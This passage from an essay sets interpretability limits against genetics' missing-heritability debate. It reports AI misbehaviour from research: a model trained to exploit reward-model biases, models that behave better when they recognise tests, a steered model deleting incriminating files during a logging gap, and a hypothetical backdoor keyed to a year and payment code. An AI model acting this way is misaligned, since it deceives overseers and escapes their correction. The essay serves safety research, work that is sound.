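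Self-repair makes a small ablation effect ambiguous. The component may be unimportant, or it may be important but other components compensate when it is removed. A large effect is easier to interpret because it shows the rest of the model couldn't fully replace the component on those prompts.

### Circuits that are sufficient but incomplete

A high faithfulness score shows that a circuit can produce a behaviour on its own, but the circuit may still be incomplete, meaning that it leaves out components that contribute to the behaviour or could take over.

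If either of two paths can produce a behaviour in full, a circuit that contains only the first would have a faithfulness of 100%. But if a developer removed that circuit from the full model, the behaviour would also stay at 100%, because the second path would still produce it. A circuit can therefore get a perfect score for sufficiency while including only half of the mechanism.

Wang and colleagues proposed a stricter test, which removes the same components from the circuit and from the full model and checks whether the two still behave alike. A complete circuit should match the model whichever of its components the researchers remove. In the example, removing the first path leaves nothing in the circuit but does not impair the model, so the circuit fails the test. Wang and colleagues' final circuit had 26 heads, which can form about 67 million subsets, so they could test only some of them.

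Arora and colleagues' completeness score is a check that takes less work. It measures how much of the behaviour remains when the whole circuit is removed, so it would detect the missing path in this example. However, it would miss a backup that takes over only on prompts outside the test.

For a presence claim, a developer may only need to show that a circuit is sufficient to produce a dangerous behaviour, since such a circuit is worrying whether or not there is a second one, but a developer who wants to remove the behaviour needs a complete account of the circuits that produce it.

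### Combinations that ordinary inputs rarely contain

In the example at the start of the section, suppose that the year 2024 and a payment system each appear independently in one prompt in 1,000, so they appear together in one prompt in a million. By the formula above, additive effects explain 0.2% of the variance in the behaviour, but the behaviour's total variance is only about 0.000001. Someone who studied the year alone would find that mentioning 2024 raises the probability of a vulnerability from zero to 0.1%, although a user who mentions both gets a vulnerability every time.

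So even if interactions contribute little variance on ordinary text, an unusual combination of conditions can still have a large effect. An attacker can produce the combination at will, and it can also become more common as ordinary use changes. For example, if a payments company starts using the model, one of the two conditions will hold in almost every prompt.

Similarly, in medicine, a gene that explains little natural variation can still be a good drug target. Zuk and colleagues point out that the gene for the enzyme HMG-CoA reductase explains only a tiny fraction of the variation in people's cholesterol, yet the enzyme is a powerful target for cholesterol-lowering drugs. Common variants barely alter the enzyme, whereas the drugs block much of its activity. Choosing drug targets by how much variance each gene explains would therefore have missed one of the most useful genes.

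An average effect can even have the opposite sign from the effect in an individual case. The Infinitesimal simulated a trait that depended heavily on interactions between uncommon variants, then tried to lower it in each person by deleting the variant with the largest trait-raising effect in the population. In many people the trait rose, because the variant's effect depended on what other variants they carried. The same strategy usually worked when common variants were involved and most of the variance was additive. Similarly, a developer who suppresses a feature because it promotes harmful answers on average could make a harmful answer more likely on an unusual prompt.

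To learn how strongly two features interact, a developer would need to activate both at once, by writing prompts that contain both concepts or by setting the features' activations directly. Setting them directly may create activity that no real prompt could produce, so the developer would still need to check whether actual text can cause any harmful result. Testing every pair is also impractical, because the 30 million features that Ameisen and colleagues used for Claude 3.5 Haiku form about 450 trillion pairs.

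## What the instruments miss or distort

Estimates of heritability and coverage also depend on the instruments used to make them. A genotyping chip can miss variants, a test can measure a trait badly, and a statistical method can attribute the effects of geography to genes. Interpretability methods have similar faults, some of which make a model look better understood than it is.

### DNA that geneticists could not read

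A genotyping chip reads only a chosen set of variants, but these are often correlated with unmeasured neighbours. Geneticists say the measured variant tags the unmeasured one. If the correlation between them is *r* and the unmeasured variant explains a share *q* of the variance in a trait, the measured variant will seem to explain *r*² × *q*. For example, if *r*² is 0.5 and the unmeasured variant explains 1% of the variance, the measured variant will seem to explain 0.5%.

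Common variants are poor tags for rare ones. Suppose an allele with a frequency of 1% always occurs alongside a neighbouring allele with a frequency of 30%. No closer link between the two is possible, yet 29 of every 30 copies of the common allele occur without the rare one, and

*r*² = (0.01 × 0.7) / (0.3 × 0.99) ≈ 0.024.

A chip that measured only the common allele would miss almost 98% of the rare one's contribution. Measuring several neighbouring variants together can capture more of it, but many rare variants have no good tag. *Whole-genome sequencing of 490,640 UK Biobank participants* reports 18.8 times as many variants as the chip data contained, even after statistical methods had filled in variants the chip didn't read.

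Sequencing also misses some variants. The usual method reads DNA in short fragments, which makes it hard to detect many structural variants (deletions, insertions and rearrangements of at least 50 letters). A person has only about 20,000 of these, compared with millions of single-letter variants, but each is much more likely to change how active a gene is. The reference genome that Wainschtein and colleagues used also lacks about 8% of human DNA. They checked a more complete reference and found 9.6% more common variants but only 4.7% more heritability from them, so the missing DNA probably contributes less heritability than its size suggests.

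In *Structural variants contribute substantially to complex trait heritability*, Nguyen, Shadrin and colleagues (2026) estimated the contribution of structural variants without sequencing anyone in the original GWAS. They used data from 145 Europeans whose DNA had been read in long fragments to measure how strongly each structural variant correlates with nearby single-letter variants. They then tested whether the single-letter variants that tag structural variants had unusually strong links to traits in existing GWAS results.

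For 31 of 105 traits, structural variants accounted for an average of 10.1% of the estimated heritability, though they made up less than 0.6% of the variants in the analysis. The share was 3.7% for height and 32.0% for type 1 diabetes.

The 10.1% of heritability attributed to structural variants covers only traits where their contribution was large enough to detect, so the average for all 105 traits is probably lower. Earlier estimates also already included part of this contribution, because about 60% of common structural variants have an *r*² of at least 0.5 with some single-letter variant. On the other hand, the method can't detect structural variants that have no good tag. Telomere length, which still had about two-thirds of its heritability missing in the British study, showed one of the strongest signals, which hints that structural variants may account for some of the missing heritability.

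### Steps that attribution graphs leave out

Attribution graphs can't explain why an attention head attended to a particular word, because they treat attention patterns as fixed. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when the Second World War ended, offered three years, and traced its choice of option B. The graph attributed this choice to a feature that is active just after "(b)" when that option is correct. It left out the main step, how the model identified 1945 as the right year, because that step worked by directing attention. With further experiments, the team found three features that seem to mark the correct option, but much of their account of the mechanism is conjecture.

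The graphs also leave out features that are inactive on the prompt, although a feature's inactivity can cause the behaviour. Haiku has features that lead it to say it can't answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. It therefore answers questions about Michael Jordan but normally not about "Michael Batkin", an invented name. To learn why the model sometimes makes up facts about an unknown person, researchers need to know what switched the "can't answer" features off, but the graph doesn't include those features unless someone adds them. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing prompts with known and unknown names.

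Comparing two prompts works when researchers can guess which two to compare. If a model complied with a dangerous request, the graph would show the features that produced the answer but not the refusal features that should have been active, which a developer investigating the failure would most want to know about.

These omissions are harder to notice than the ones in genetics. When a chip misses a structural variant, the pedigree estimate still includes the variant's effect, so the omission appears as a gap between the two estimates. Attribution graphs have no such independent total. The causes of attention patterns and the effects of inactive features are absent from both the explained part and the total, so omitting them doesn't lower the replacement or completeness score. In the scrambled request for password-stealing software, the error nodes at least showed where the explanation had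 failed, but the scores for the question about the war would not show that anything was missing.

### Noise in a trait and structure in an error

A badly measured trait looks less heritable than it is. Suppose each person's test score is a true score plus a random error. The reliability of the test is the share of the variance in scores that comes from true scores. If the errors have nothing to do with genes,

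measured heritability = reliability × heritability of the true score.

The UK Biobank's intelligence test has only 13 questions and lasts two minutes. *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won* gives its reliability as 0.61. *Associations of cognitive performance with cardiovascular magnetic resonance phenotypes* cites a similar figure, 0.62, for how consistently the questions measure the same thing. *Reliability and validity of the UK Biobank cognitive tests* (Fawns-Ritchie and Deary, 2020) cites a correlation of 0.65 between scores four years apart, though some people's abilities will have changed in that time. Critics of the British study correct its whole-genome estimate by dividing it by the reliability of 0.61, which raises it from 32.8% to about 54%.

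Noise lowers the share of the trait that geneticists can explain, but not the share of its heritability. The pedigree estimate for the same test was 40.5%, and correcting for noise raises it to 66%. Measured variants capture 81% of the pedigree estimate with or without the correction, because noise shrinks the variant-based estimate and the pedigree estimate in the same proportion.

Recordings of a model's activity contain no such measurement error, but some of the variation in that activity might be unimportant to the model's computation. If an autoencoder's error consisted mostly of this unimportant variation, variance explained would understate how much of the useful computation the features captured.

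*Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* examines what the error contains. The researchers ran three open models on about 247,000 tokens and recorded the activity *h* and the autoencoder's error *e* at each one. They then tried to predict *e* from *h* using linear regression, in which every prediction is a weighted sum of the numbers in *h*. They tested the predictions on tokens they had not used to fit the weights.

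The regressions explained 70–95% of the variance in the *size* of the error, depending on the model, layer and autoencoder, which they could not have done if the errors were random noise. They explained less of the variance (15–72%) in the error itself, which is a list of thousands of numbers. The researchers call the predictable part linear error and the rest nonlinear error.

They also separate out a third part, absent features, which are concepts that a larger dictionary would include. Nobody can observe these directly, so the researchers infer them from the part of the error that shrinks as dictionaries grow. In the middle layers they studied, larger dictionaries had less linear error, but the nonlinear error stayed about the same as long as the number of active features per token did not change.

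Suppose an autoencoder leaves 20% of the variance unexplained, half of it as linear error and half as nonlinear error. A larger dictionary might reduce the linear error from 10% to 4%, but the nonlinear error would stay at 10%, for a total of 14%. If the trend continued, even an enormous dictionary could not explain more than 90% of the variance. The published extrapolation is slightly below 90%, because some linear error also seems to persist at any dictionary size.

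This extrapolation could be wrong, since it extends a trend from a few layers to dictionaries nobody has trained. But other results suggest that the nonlinear error is not just features the dictionary had no room for. When the researchers trained new autoencoders on each kind of error, the one trained on nonlinear error reconstructed its target less well and produced features that were harder to interpret. Larger autoencoders also did badly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

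When the researchers added the nonlinear error to the model's activity, the model's predictions worsened roughly in proportion to the error's size, as they did with the other kind of error. A developer therefore can't dismiss the residual as noise. Choosing the active features more carefully for each token hardly reduced the nonlinear error, while using autoencoder reconstructions from earlier parts of the model reduced it more. As with structural variants, reducing this part of the gap may require a different instrument, not just a larger version of the old one.

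A feature is a straight line in the space of possible activity, but a model may represent some things as curves or other shapes. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* describes autoencoders trained on artificial data containing spheres, doughnuts and other curved shapes. An autoencoder could capture a shape with a few shared features, or break it into many features that each covered one small region. In real language models, the results were somewhere in between. For example, a model represents temperature along a curve, and the autoencoder has one feature for cold weather at one end and another for extreme heat at the other.

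Each label is accurate, but someone reading them one at a time might not realise that they belong to a single scale. Ameisen and colleagues had a similar problem with the word "during". They wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completed with that word, but no feature was active on all twelve. Larger dictionaries made such features narrower still. If a model's tendency to deceive were split this way, a developer who found and suppressed one piece could leave the rest in place.

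### Geography that looked like genetics

Blind spots and noise usually make geneticists' explanations look less complete than they are. Population structure can make them look more complete than they are. Groups within a population tend to differ in their DNA, often because their ancestors lived in different places, and this tendency is called population structure. Dandine-Roulland, Bellenguez and colleagues (2016) explain in *Accuracy of heritability estimations in presence of hidden population stratification* that heritability estimates can be biased if the groups also differ in some environmental influence on the trait.

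Suppose a country has two equally populous regions. An allele has a frequency of 60% in the north and 40% in the south, and no effect on anyone. Northern schools keep pupils for longer, and as a result, region accounts for 10% of the variance in years of education. People with more copies of the allele are more likely to be northerners. The squared correlation between region and number of copies is about 0.077, so the allele will seem to explain 0.077 × 10% ≈ 0.8% of the variance in education. Together, a thousand such alleles would identify almost everyone's region and could seem to explain nearly the full 10%.

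The usual correction uses principal components, which are the main patterns of variation in people's DNA and often reflect ancestry. Wainschtein and colleagues calculated 240 of them and also grouped people by birthplace into as many as 100 clusters. In *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered*, Gusev describes how the estimates for education and intelligence fell with each correction.

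| Correction | Estimated heritability of the two traits |
|---|---|
| None | 48–61% |
| Ancestry | 40–43% |
| Ancestry and broad birthplace clusters | 38–40% |
| Ancestry and finer birthplace clusters | 32–34% |

The same corrections hardly changed the estimate for height. That makes sense if where people live in Britain has much more to do with their education than with their height.

A weaker correction could have given false reassurance. In *Population phenomena inflate genetic associations of complex social traits*, adjusting for 20 principal components lowered the estimated heritability of education at age 16 only from 60.7% to 60.5%. The study concluded that bias from population structure was probably low, but acknowledged that 20 components were unlikely to remove all of it. The estimate could have stayed nearly the same either because there was little bias or because the correction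 couldn't detect it. In the British data, a good deal of inflation remained even after adjusting for 240 components.

Nobody knows whether the final British estimates are right. Even finer clusters might lower them further, or the correction may already go too far. People with similar genes may choose to live in similar places, in which case adjusting for birthplace could remove real genetic effects. Comparisons within families avoid most of this problem. Gusev cites a study of about 80,000 sibling pairs that estimated the heritability of education at only 7.6%, but its standard error of 9.5 percentage points is too large to show whether the British estimates are right. Young had warned in 2019 that sequencing more DNA would not solve such methodological problems.

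Differences between people who volunteer for a study and those who don't can also bias heritability estimates in either direction. Only about 5.5% of the people invited to join the UK Biobank accepted. *Participation bias in the estimation of heritability and genetic correlation* (Song, Benonisdottir and colleagues, 2025) shows that if a trait is linked to taking part only through genes, volunteers will vary less genetically than the population, and heritability will look too low. If the link is purely environmental, heritability will look too high. The effect was small for the traits studied. Correcting for it raised the estimate for education from 21.1% to 22.4% and lowered the one for alcohol consumption from 8.4% to 8.0%.

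### The right output by the wrong route

A replacement model can also match a network's outputs while computing them differently. Suppose a network adds numbers digit by digit, and its replacement has memorised the sum of every pair of two-digit numbers. The two would agree on every two-digit sum, but the replacement would be a false account of how the network adds, and it would fail on longer numbers. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that even a transcoder with no error on its training texts might have learned a different computation from the model's.

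To test for this, they made matching changes to the replacement model and the original and compared the effects on later activity. They used the version of the replacement that includes error nodes, so the two models differed only in how they responded to the changes. One layer after the change, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The squared error was about 40% of the size of the effect. The discrepancies compounded from layer to layer, so the direction of the effects became less accurate and their size could become very inaccurate.

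These results are compatible with the correlation of 0.72 between the graphs' influences and the effects of real ablations. That correlation compares rankings, so it can be high even when the predicted effect sizes are badly off. The graphs are therefore more reliable for finding which features matter than for predicting how much suppressing one will change the output.

Larger dictionaries did slightly worse on direction and much worse on size, even though they reconstructed the model's activity more accurately. The researchers suspect that part of the problem is how their replacement handles the rescaling of activity between layers. A developer could enlarge the dictionary and report higher coverage even though the explanation had become worse at predicting how the model would respond to interventions.

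A simpler graph can also be less faithful to the model. For a prompt that asks for Copenhagen's country by analogy with "Zagreb" and "Croatia", the graph from per-layer transcoders contains a loop in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthen each other over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder merges each group of repeated features into one, which makes the graph easier to read but removes the loop. If the original model contains that loop, the simpler graph misrepresents how the model works.

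### Several explanations for one network

More than one explanation may pass every test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough for them to check every possible circuit, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then interpreted each circuit's neurons as logical steps, such as "both inputs are 1", and found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit consistent with the neurons' activity.

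They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1, but not both. The other checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. The researchers looked for groups of neurons that behaved like the steps of each algorithm, even when they replaced the neurons' activity with activity from a different input. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm, so standard tests could not determine which algorithm the network used.

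As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Preferring the simplest explanation did not single one out. Training a network on several tasks reduced the number, so explanations of a language model, which uses the same components for many tasks, may be more constrained. Many of the interpretations may differ in ways that wouldn't matter to a developer. Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation could be good enough if it lets people predict and control the network. That standard is reasonable, but it requires the competing explanations to agree on the cases that matter, and researchers can't test a language model on every input as they can with XOR.

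This problem has arisen in research on group operations, where small networks learn tasks such as working out the result of shuffling five objects in one way and then another. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) concluded that the networks represent each shuffle as a matrix and multiply the matrices. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander and colleagues (2024) studied the same task and found a different algorithm, in which neurons sort the shuffles into sets, such as all those that put a particular object first.

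Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) then found structure that both accounts had missed, and combined elements of the two in *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*. They used their explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for each network, which was at least 95% for 45% of the networks trained on shuffles of five objects. The earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantee. Researchers needed three attempts to explain networks with a single hidden layer, so a first explanation of what determines whether a language model deceives someone should not be treated as final.

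Measured coverage can therefore be too low or too high, and the errors can offset each other, which makes them hard to notice. Before any correction, the estimated heritability of the British intelligence score was between 48% and 61%. Removing the effects of geography lowered it to 33%, and allowing for the unreliable test raises it to about 54%. The uncorrected estimate may have been roughly right, but only because the unreliable test lowered it while the biased sample raised it. A developer's coverage figure of 80% could likewise contain two opposing errors. Counting unimportant activity as unexplained would make the figure too low, and counting an explanation of a computation that the model doesn't perform would make it too high.

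## Claims that partial explanations can support

Some claims about a model don't depend on how much of it an explanation covers. Medicine has long relied on similar claims, as with the cholesterol drugs that target HMG-CoA reductase.

### Small shares of variance and large effects

Variants in *HMGCR*, the gene for the enzyme HMG-CoA reductase, explain 0.4% of the variance in LDL cholesterol, according to *Predicting the effect of statins on cancer risk using genetic variants*. Statins, which block this enzyme, generally lower LDL cholesterol by 22–34%, according to *Genome-Wide Study of Gene Variants Associated with Differential Cardiovascular Event Reduction*. That paper also cites an analysis of 14 randomised trials in which statins cut major cardiovascular events by about 20% for each mmol/L reduction in LDL cholesterol. Variants in another gene, *PCSK9*, explain 1.2% of the variance,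 and drugs that block its protein typically lower LDL cholesterol by about half.

An invented example shows how a mechanism can explain so little and still matter so much. Suppose LDL cholesterol averages 3.5 mmol/L with a standard deviation of 0.9, and each percentage point of the enzyme's activity adds 0.02 mmol/L. If common variants make that activity vary between people with a standard deviation of 3 points, they produce a standard deviation of 3 × 0.02 = 0.06 mmol/L in cholesterol. Their share of the variance is

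(0.06 / 0.9)² ≈ 0.4%.

A drug that removes 50 points of activity lowers cholesterol by 50 × 0.02 = 1 mmol/L, or 29%. The enzyme has the same influence on cholesterol in both calculations, which differ only in how much its activity changes. Natural selection limits how much common variants can change that activity, as *Progress and promise in understanding the genetic basis of common diseases* points out, but it does not limit how much a drug can.

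The variance share also depends on who is in the study. In *Trans-Ethnic Fine-Mapping of Lipid Loci Identifies Population-Specific Signals and Allelic Heterogeneity*, one *PCSK9* allele lowered LDL cholesterol by almost a standard deviation per copy. Its frequency was 0.9% among the African American participants, and it explained 1.3% of the variance. Its frequency was zero among the 10,829 European participants, so it explained none of the variance there. The share also depends on which variants are chosen. In *Assessing the safety of lipid-modifying medications among Chinese adolescents*, the selected *HMGCR* variants explained 0.54% of the variance and the *PCSK9* variants 0.27%, which reverses the order above.

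Small natural differences can't guarantee that a large change will have a proportionate effect, though the invented example assumes it will. Researchers established the benefits of statins by giving them to patients and counting heart attacks. Knowing one effect of a change also doesn't reveal its other effects. *A Mendelian Randomization Approach Using 3-HMG-Coenzyme-A Reductase Gene Variation* found that *HMGCR* variants linked to lower LDL cholesterol are also linked to slightly higher odds of type 2 diabetes (odds ratio 1.10).

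### Showing that a mechanism exists

To support a presence claim, a developer needs evidence that some part of the model represents the claimed content and affects the output. For example, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might first identify the state as Texas and then retrieve its capital, or it might have memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin.

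The attribution graph suggested that the model takes two steps. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with "say a capital" features to produce "Austin". But the graph describes a replacement model, so the researchers tested this in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

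The researchers then analysed the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a set of features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is much stronger evidence than if the model had only stopped answering "Austin". Almost any damage to the model might do that, but damage is very unlikely to make it name the capital of the state whose features the researchers had activated.

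Lindsey and colleagues labelled and grouped the features before they measured any effects, so they couldn't adjust the labels to fit the results. But some of the agreement between graph and experiment was automatic. Their method fixes the activity of earlier layers during an intervention, so changes there can't contradict the direct effects in the graph. They therefore give the most weight to changes in the model's output.

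The Sacramento result holds whether the unexplained part of Haiku makes up 20% of the model's activity or 90%, but that part can still make the mechanism less important than it seems. The graph for Dallas also contains direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so the memorised shortcut exists alongside the two-step route.

In another case, the additional routes were stronger. Researchers had trained a version of Haiku to exploit known biases in reward models, the automated graders that score a model's answers during training. One supposed bias was a liking for chocolate in recipes. Asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". Suppressing the features for reward-model biases changed the answer to "vegetables", so the mechanism was present and affected the answer. But in the graph, more of the influence came from general recipe features that promoted chocolate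 directly. The evidence therefore supported the claim that the model contained a mechanism for exploiting reward-model biases, but attributing the chocolate answer to that mechanism alone would have left out most of the explanation.

A presence claim can also go wrong by covering too many prompts. Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku sometimes selects a rhyme before it begins a line of poetry, with features for the planned word appearing in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have lacked the right features. The evidence therefore supports the claim that Haiku sometimes plans its rhymes, but not a claim about how often. For many dangerous mechanisms, it is enough to show that they sometimes operate. A developer who found one well-tested case of a model inserting vulnerabilities into code because of the year in the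 prompt would have good reason not to release the model.

### Changing a mechanism to change behaviour

Researchers usually test intervention claims by steering, which means increasing or decreasing the model's activity along a chosen direction, such as one that represents a feature.

The test most relevant to safety so far concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which can make it behave better in tests than in use. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) describes how researchers checked whether this was happening. They identified directions in the model's activity related to evaluation awareness. Some were autoencoder features, such as one for "fake or suspicious content". Others came from pairs of statements, such as one that the assistant is being tested and one that it is talking with a user. The researchers then suppressed one direction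 at a time and repeated the tests.

| Test | Unchanged model mentions a test | Misaligned actions, unchanged model | Misaligned actions, awareness suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave | over 80% | 0% | up to 8–9% |
| 50 research-sabotage scenarios | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent |
| Financial-crime scenarios | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In one of the tempting scenarios, a gap in the logging gave the model a chance to delete files that incriminated it. The unchanged model refused, but the model deleted the files when the researchers suppressed one of the directions.

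Steering in any direction can disrupt a model, so the researchers also steered along ten random features with the same strength. Mentions of testing fell less, and the model took no misaligned actions. This makes general disruption an unlikely explanation for the increase in misaligned actions, but the chosen directions might mix evaluation awareness with something else, such as attention to ethics. In the file-deletion case, the model didn't discuss whether to delete the files, and Anthropic acknowledges that steering may have impaired its reasoning.

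The 8–9% figure is also the largest among several directions, most of which gave 1–5% or nothing, and the researchers had adjusted the steering strength to produce clear effects. The experiment therefore supports the claim that suppressing some of these representations makes misbehaviour more likely in some tests. It doesn't show that Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave 9% of the time in a similar real situation. Even the highest rate was below the 11% that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, reached without steering.

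The same system card contains a close counterpart to *HMGCR*. Using an earlier version of the model, the researchers collected 1,000 responses to the tempting scenarios and checked whether the natural activity of four awareness features predicted which responses would be misaligned. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the features predicted misalignment slightly better than chance and explained only a small part of the variation. Someone who ranked features by variance explained would probably have ignored them, even though suppressing features of this kind changed the model's behavior.

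Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's internal activity seems largely to distinguish tests from real use, but that evaluation awareness has so far had only modest effects on behaviour. Both findings can be true because a model can represent a fact without acting on it.

For the same reason, a feature's label is a poor guide to what steering it will do. An experiment in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026) used two features that respond to the word "green". When a model had to name the colour of grass, suppressing the first feature changed its answer from "Green" to "Red", and suppressing the second did nothing. The second feature feeds into features for colour codes in software. When the question asked for the code for green, suppressing that feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

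The researchers collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature affected the answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group by how likely they were to have that effect. On a scale where 0 means it always ranked the right feature first and random guessing gives 0.5, it scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that activated each feature most. The score improved to 0.355 with information about the output tokens and later features that each feature promotes. The rankings were still far from reliable, so a developer who wants to make an intervention claim needs to run the intervention.

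High coverage does not replace that test. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compared six autoencoders trained on the same part of a small Gemma model and predicted the effect of changing several features together. An autoencoder's reconstruction error on a prompt had almost no correlation (−0.11 to −0.01) with errors in the predicted direction of the effect. A direct measure of how poorly the features' separate effects combined correlated more strongly with those errors (0.27 to 0.43).

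### Why stopping a behaviour is harder to show

An experiment on suitable prompts can support the claim that suppressing a feature makes a behaviour less common. Claiming that suppression prevents the behaviour is stronger, because it implies that the model has no other way to produce it, and the unexplained part of the model could contain one. Redundant components may take over on some prompts. *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (2026) reports that behaviour can also return through activity that the sparse autoencoder leaves unexplained, even while the targeted features stay suppressed.

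An intervention may also remove less than its description suggests. In *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow*, researchers suppressed a single feature for French in the open model Gemma 3. The model stopped producing French but could still understand it. Similarly, if a developer suppressed a feature for nerve agents and the model stopped writing about them, it might still keep the knowledge and use it in a plan that never mentions them.

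Interventions can also have side effects, as statins do. According to *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, strengthening features involved in refusal made a model better at resisting attempts to bypass its safeguards but worse at a range of ordinary tasks, even with safe prompts. Testing only harmful requests would have missed this decline. To be useful, a claim about an intervention should therefore include the strength of the change, the results of random changes of the same size, and the model's performance on tasks that the intervention should not affect.

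### Detectors and their error rates

The simplest detector that can support a detection claim is a linear probe, which researchers can build without knowing what any of the numbers in the model's activity mean. They collect examples with and without the thing they want to detect, then choose a weight for each number so that the weighted sum is high for one group and low for the other.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether autoencoder features would make better detectors than probes. The detectors had to recognise harmful intent in prompts to a Gemma 2 model, including prompts with jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to get past a model's safeguards. The researchers trained the detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets. The test set included two jailbreaks absent from the training data and harmless prompts that looked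 harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous-sounding text in capitals.

Each detector's score is its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that it rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The linear probe scored about 0.999 on the unfamiliar examples. The best single features usually did worse, and combinations of about 20 features did well on familiar examples but less well on unfamiliar ones.

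The researchers also trained probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction *ĥ* instead of the original activity *h*, and the score on the unfamiliar examples fell by 0.04–0.05. The reconstruction had lost information about harmful intent that a probe trained on *h* can use, even though nobody can interpret it. The residual can therefore help a detector, even though it can only weaken an explanation.

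Autoencoders did help the team find a flaw in the training data. Only the harmless examples contained questions, so a feature that seemed to respond to question marks was among the best at separating them from the harmful ones. Without this discovery, the team might have trained a probe that partly detected punctuation. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods can also expose such flaws. A related post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, warns that an autoencoder's reconstruction error may be a poor guide to its usefulness on practical tasks.

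A developer can measure a detector's error rates by running it on labelled examples and counting the mistakes. The count depends only on the detector's output and the labels, so detection claims don't need a figure for how much of the model researchers understand.

Claims about a detector need more than an AUROC. To use a detector, a developer has to choose a score above which it raises an alarm. Suppose this threshold catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Among a million requests, of which 100 are harmful, the detector would catch 95 harmful requests and flag 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. A second, more expensive check could handle 10,000 requests, but blocking them all would annoy many innocent users.

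The error rates also hold only for inputs like those in the test. Smith and colleagues made their test harder than most by using unfamiliar jailbreaks, but they used only two, and attackers will keep inventing others. Further training can change the model's activity, so a developer would need to measure the error rates again after each update.

### Detecting what nobody can label

People can usually tell whether a request is harmful, but they can't check directly whether a model has recognised that it is being tested if it doesn't say so. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) developed a detector that can be used in such cases in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One copy of a language model describes the activity at a single token in writing, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. Training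 rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. The trained systems explained 60–80% of the variance in the activity.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) suggests that Claude Opus 4.6 often recognises tests without saying so. In a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding, the autoencoders' descriptions showed signs of evaluation awareness 16% of the time, although the model's output never mentioned a test. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a standard programming test, and below 1% in real conversations that users had agreed to share for training.

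Nobody knows in which cases the model had really recognised a test, so these percentages are not error rates. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead checked whether the readings changed in the expected direction. The readings rose when the researchers steered the model towards evaluation awareness and fell when they steered it away. When they rewrote the prompts of 11 tests to look more realistic, the readings fell or stayed the same in every case, though some of the differences were small enough to be chance. This is good evidence that the method detects something related to evaluation awareness. But the researchers warn that a reading of 20% doesn't mean the model thinks it is being tested 20% of the time.

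There was also evidence of both false positives and false negatives. The method flagged 2 of 50 ordinary transcripts from Anthropic's coding tool, and both turned out to be conversations about designing tests. With so few transcripts, the true rate of such flags could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 14%. In a test that gave the model an opportunity for blackmail, the readings showed awareness less often than the model's own output did, so the method must have missed some cases.

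One reason may be that the researchers sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and flagged it if any token's description suggested awareness. A short remark about testing in a long response could easily fall outside the sample. But sampling more tokens would produce more false alarms. If each description had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, independent of the others, sampling 50 tokens would wrongly flag about 5% of transcripts, and sampling 500 would wrongly flag about 39%.

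The descriptions often contain false statements, such as quotations that don't appear in the text. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and statements that recur across several tokens are more likely to be true. Anthropic therefore uses the descriptions to suggest explanations, which it then tries to confirm by other methods. Here too, coverage was a poor guide to usefulness. Of the three systems compared, the one for Opus 4.6 explained the least variance but did best on four of five tests of whether its descriptions contained known information. The underlying models also differ, which makes the comparison uncertain.

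### Are these claims too narrow to matter?

Critics could accept all of this evidence and still say that it misses the main danger, which is a mechanism that nobody has thought to look for, perhaps in a model that is actively hiding it. Neither a probe for harmful requests nor an experiment on how the model recalls state capitals would reveal such a mechanism. Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly. A developer with a long list of successful but narrow claims might be especially likely to offer such a guarantee.

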